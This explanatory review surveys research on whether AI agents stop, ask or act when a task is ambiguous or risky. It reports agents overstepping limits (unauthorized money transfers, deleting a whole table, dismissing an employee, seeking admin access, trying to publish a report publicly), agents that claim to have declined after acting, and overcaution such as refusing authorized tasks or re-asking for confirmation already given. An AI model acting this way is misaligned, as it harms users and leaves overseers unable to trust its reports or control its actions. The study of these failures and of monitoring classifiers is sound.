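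When a task would change something, a program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message declined or asked a question. The agent passed only if both checks agreed. When a task called only for a report, only the language model's judgment counted.

An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. Thirteen models scored below 50 percent, and the average was 45.7 percent.

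On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and abstained correctly in 59.1 percent of the others. If the two abilities were unrelated, an average model would get both tasks right in about 48 percent of the pairs (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual figure. Within a pair, a model that completed the task where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain in the other. An agent's skill at a task is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will notice a reason to stop.

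The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly 90.5 percent of the time and abstained correctly 65.4 percent of the time. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5 percent and 79.0 percent. Which model is better depends on how common traps are and how much harm they do. If one task in twenty is a trap and every failure to abstain does harm, Opus 4.7 is better only when a wrong action is at least 20 times as bad as a missed task.

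The reason for abstaining also made a large difference. The averages below come from the scores that Liu and colleagues report for each model.

| Why the agent should abstain | Pairs passed, average of 17 models | Pairs passed, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources give conflicting evidence | 28% | 40% |
| The constraints contradict each other | 33% | 69% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% | 53% |
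| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% | 53% |
| A needed detail is missing | 51% | 69% |
| A risk emerges during the work | 55% | 74% |
| An essential tool fails | 56% | 76% |
| The agent lacks a suitable tool | 67% | 97% |

The contract with two "final" versions belongs in the fourth row. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only a third of the pairs in that row, and GLM-5 did best. Each row has between 30 and 39 pairs, so one pair moves a model's score by about 3 points. Even so, agents were clearly better at noticing a missing tool than a missing or contradictory fact. One likely reason is that an agent can guess a missing fact, whereas a missing tool stops it anyway.

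### Acting first and objecting afterward

When the models should have abstained, they clearly did so in 59.9 percent of runs. In another 17.8 percent, they took no critical action but didn't say they were holding back. This does no direct harm, but a user who finds nothing done in the morning won't know that the agent needs an answer. In 19.7 percent of runs, the agent neither held back nor objected.

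The most worrying runs are the remaining 115 (2.6 percent), in which the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined. In one task, the user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on another, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. This kind of failure was rare overall, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each produced it in roughly one in ten of the runs where they should have left something unchanged.

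In 74 percent of the failures that depended on information discovered during the work, a tool had already shown the agent the problem and the agent went ahead anyway, so more warnings would not have prevented them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

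The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5 percent of those tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that called only for a report. The benchmark didn't compare reversible changes with irreversible ones, but these figures give little reason to expect that a model will, by default, be more cautious about deleting something than summarizing it.

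### Newer models and unstated assumptions

Several later tests include newer models than those in AgentAbstain, though on different tasks. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with a simulated user who could answer questions. When information was missing, the larger GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google's models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, more often filled the gap without asking or telling the user. For example, a model might plan a trip assuming that the user has a car, and the user might book a room before noticing.

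The models split the same way when the user's requirements couldn't all be met. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while Qwen and Google's models more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear.

Stating an assumption works well for advice, because the user can reject the advice after reading it. It works less well for the contract, because if the agent sends one of the files and reports which one it took to be final, the user learns about any mistake after the client does. The agent would do better to state its assumption in a draft.

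An agent can also mistake a question for an instruction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real programming sessions and had a language model continue each one in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek made the change.

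These rates probably overstate the problem. A human reviewer agreed with the automated judge in seven of ten sampled sessions. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Lim and Neo estimate that the reviewer would have confirmed 55 percent of the cases the judge flagged. The reviewer and the judge disagreed about edits to comments and documents, which the test's rules counted even though they don't affect how a program runs.

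More capable models have not heeded warnings more reliably, at least when answering questions. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents a search tool that could refuse when its results didn't contain the answer. Two smaller models abstained 79.5 percent of the time after a bare refusal and 92.5 percent after a direct instruction, but only 29.2 percent after a mild warning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory, and Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, complied no more often than Sonnet 5.5. Their answers were right for 39 percent of these questions, so ignoring the refusal was sometimes useful. Ignoring a refusal is less likely to be harmless when an agent is about to send a contract.

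### Why guessing can score better than asking

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that developers' own tests encourage agents to proceed without good grounds, a tendency they call compliance bias. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a completed task and 0 for anything else, and an agent's guess has a probability g of being right. Guessing earns g on average and stopping earns 0, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong action lost 4 points instead, guessing would earn

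g − 4(1 − g)

which is above zero only when g is more than 80 percent.

Several well-known benchmarks lack such a penalty. In its database tasks, AgentBench compares the final table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that checked it. WebArena limits steps, so an agent that stops to check may run out before it finishes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite research showing that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They expect training to discourage holding back too, because raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers.

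In one of their examples, a program that returned only empty responses scored 38 percent on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, which was higher than GPT-4o's score. Benchmarks can therefore reward doing nothing, as well as guessing, if they score only the final result and not whether the agent had grounds for what it did.

### A check outside the model

They propose that the agent pause, identify what is missing, and choose its next step accordingly. If the user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent should ask. If it can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check and hand the task to a person if the check fails. If nobody has approved a binding action, it should describe exactly what it is about to do and ask for permission.

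Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built this into a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The program checks that the required fields are present, tries up to five times to confirm the current state, and has a separate model judge whether the user authorized the action. They tested seven models on 144 simulated scenarios from personnel and computing work. The correct response was to pause in 120 scenarios, where something was missing, and to act in the other 24, where the user had supplied it.

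The table shows four of the seven models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous actions blocked, and the second is the share of authorized tasks completed.

| Model | No added safeguard | Written instruction to be careful | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
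| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the separate check, all seven models blocked between 87.5 and 91 percent of the hazardous actions and completed between 75 and 92 percent of the authorized tasks. Without any safeguard, they blocked 51 to 80 percent of the hazardous actions and completed 25 to 92 percent of the authorized tasks. With a written instruction, some models completed very few authorized tasks. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

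The results support the check more strongly than the theory of compliance bias. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about seven in ten authorized tasks even without a safeguard, which is hard to explain as pressure to proceed. Usefulness was tested on 24 scenarios, so each one changes a model's score by about 4 points. Some models also completed far more authorized tasks with the check in place. A program that can only delay or stop a tool call doesn't explain that increase by itself, and the instructions that accompanied it may have contributed.

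### When the agent's question goes unanswered

These tests show whether an agent pauses, but they show little about what it does next if nobody replies. In AgentAbstain, a request for clarification counts as a success and ends the run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also count a blocked action as a success. An agent could therefore pass by asking which contract is final, even if it would go on to send one after getting no answer.

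Their recovery steps also depend heavily on people to supply a missing detail, approve a binding action or take over a task. When no one is available, an agent can complete only the limited check, which might show whether an upload succeeded but not which contract the user meant.

*RECEIPT* (2026) comes closer to the problem. It tested 158 commands that stop to ask for input when nobody is there to respond. The question comes from the program the agent runs, not from the agent. The study distinguishes programs that report failure, programs that report success without doing the work, and programs that act without confirmation. When the input channel closes, the program receives an end-of-file signal instead of a reply, but the agent can't tell from the result which one the program received. The agent may therefore report that it deleted old contracts when nothing was deleted, or that nothing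 went wrong when the program acted without confirmation.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for missing replies, learned in simulated customer service. After two timeouts or two replies of "I don't know", the agent stops asking and transfers the customer to a human, with a one-sentence summary. This prevents endless questions but requires a second person to be available.

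Drafting without sending is easier to test. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) uses tasks with both an internal step, such as saving a draft, and an outward one, such as sending it, to distinguish agents that take neither step, only the first, or both. The benchmark gives credit for stopping at the draft only if the agent asks for approval of the particular action and the log shows that it stopped there. "Shall I continue?" isn't specific enough. In the contract case, an agent that met this standard would leave the user a finished email and a question about one attachment.

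### What agent software does without a person

The software around a model often determines what happens after the model asks a question, regardless of what the model would have chosen. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, an agent that needs permission or asks a clarifying question pauses until the application returns a response. The application's developer therefore decides what happens if no one replies. nocode.tech reports that version 2.1.198 of Claude Code sent the model an instruction to use its best judgment after 60 seconds without a reply.

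A software bug can also leave the decision to the agent. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user of the programming tool Cursor reports that unanswered questions came back to the agent marked as skipped. The company's staff confirmed the bug, which occurred when an idle connection dropped. The user worked around it by instructing agents to ignore the skip message, ask again in ordinary text and end their turn.

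If an agent turns to other work while it waits, the software has to keep track of the pending request. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the details of an action that needs approval, then runs it exactly as first proposed once approval arrives. The agent therefore can't change the request after a person approves it, but conditions can still change before the action runs. If a colleague adds a file to the folder at eight and approval arrives at nine, the action could delete the new file along with the old contracts. The program should check the folder again before it acts.

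Most permission systems sort actions by how much harm they could do. The scientific agent in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) can read records and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before it submits a computing job or writes elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because writing there could change the agent's own permissions. The system has a setting that lets the agent act without any confirmation, but its developers have not moved any kind of action to it.

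Joshi's rule of refusing any action that needs an absent person's approval likewise allows edits inside the project and read-only commands. The harness should check whether someone is present separately for each task. If it marks a whole conversation as attended because the user once typed a message, a scheduled task that starts in that conversation at midnight runs with the user's authority.

Refusing at once may make the agent fail its task, which is sometimes the right result. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for long-running scientific agents, never approves high-risk actions automatically. It saves the conversation and files before waiting for an answer, and it records whether anyone is attending to the request. If nobody is, the agent can stop, and the person can resume from the saved work later. Joshi adds that a refusal should identify who or what refused and state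 that the action did not take place, because a model that receives only "denied" may try to get around the refusal. No one has tested whether models do this less often after a clearer message.

These systems resemble the fallback rule that allows only reversible actions, but they don't detect ambiguity. They could stop an agent from deleting the old contracts or emailing the client, but an agent that had misunderstood the request could still spend all night revising the wrong file.

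### Replacing the absent reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier blocks tool calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so the work stops if nobody is present.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced one permission prompt during a programming session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts, about 5 percent refused. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk.

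A block rate of 89 percent is still low for an agent that works alone for long periods. If an agent attempted ten dangerous commands and the classifier's errors were independent, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one got through. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

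### Harm from loose instructions and improvised fallbacks

A vague request can lead an agent to do serious damage. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a catalogue of failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a record, and the agent deletes the whole database table. In another, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. The safe part of each task was easy to identify. The first agent could have shown which record it was about to delete, and the second could have given the advice and stopped.

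Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode blocked an action before it did harm. In one, during a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an agent that needed read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control.

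In the remaining case, the agent's fallback was dangerous. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This would have completed a version of the task, but failing would have been much safer. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The classifier now never approves sending code or secrets outside the organization, even if the user asks, so users who want that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An agent working overnight would have to leave such a report where it was until someone arrived.
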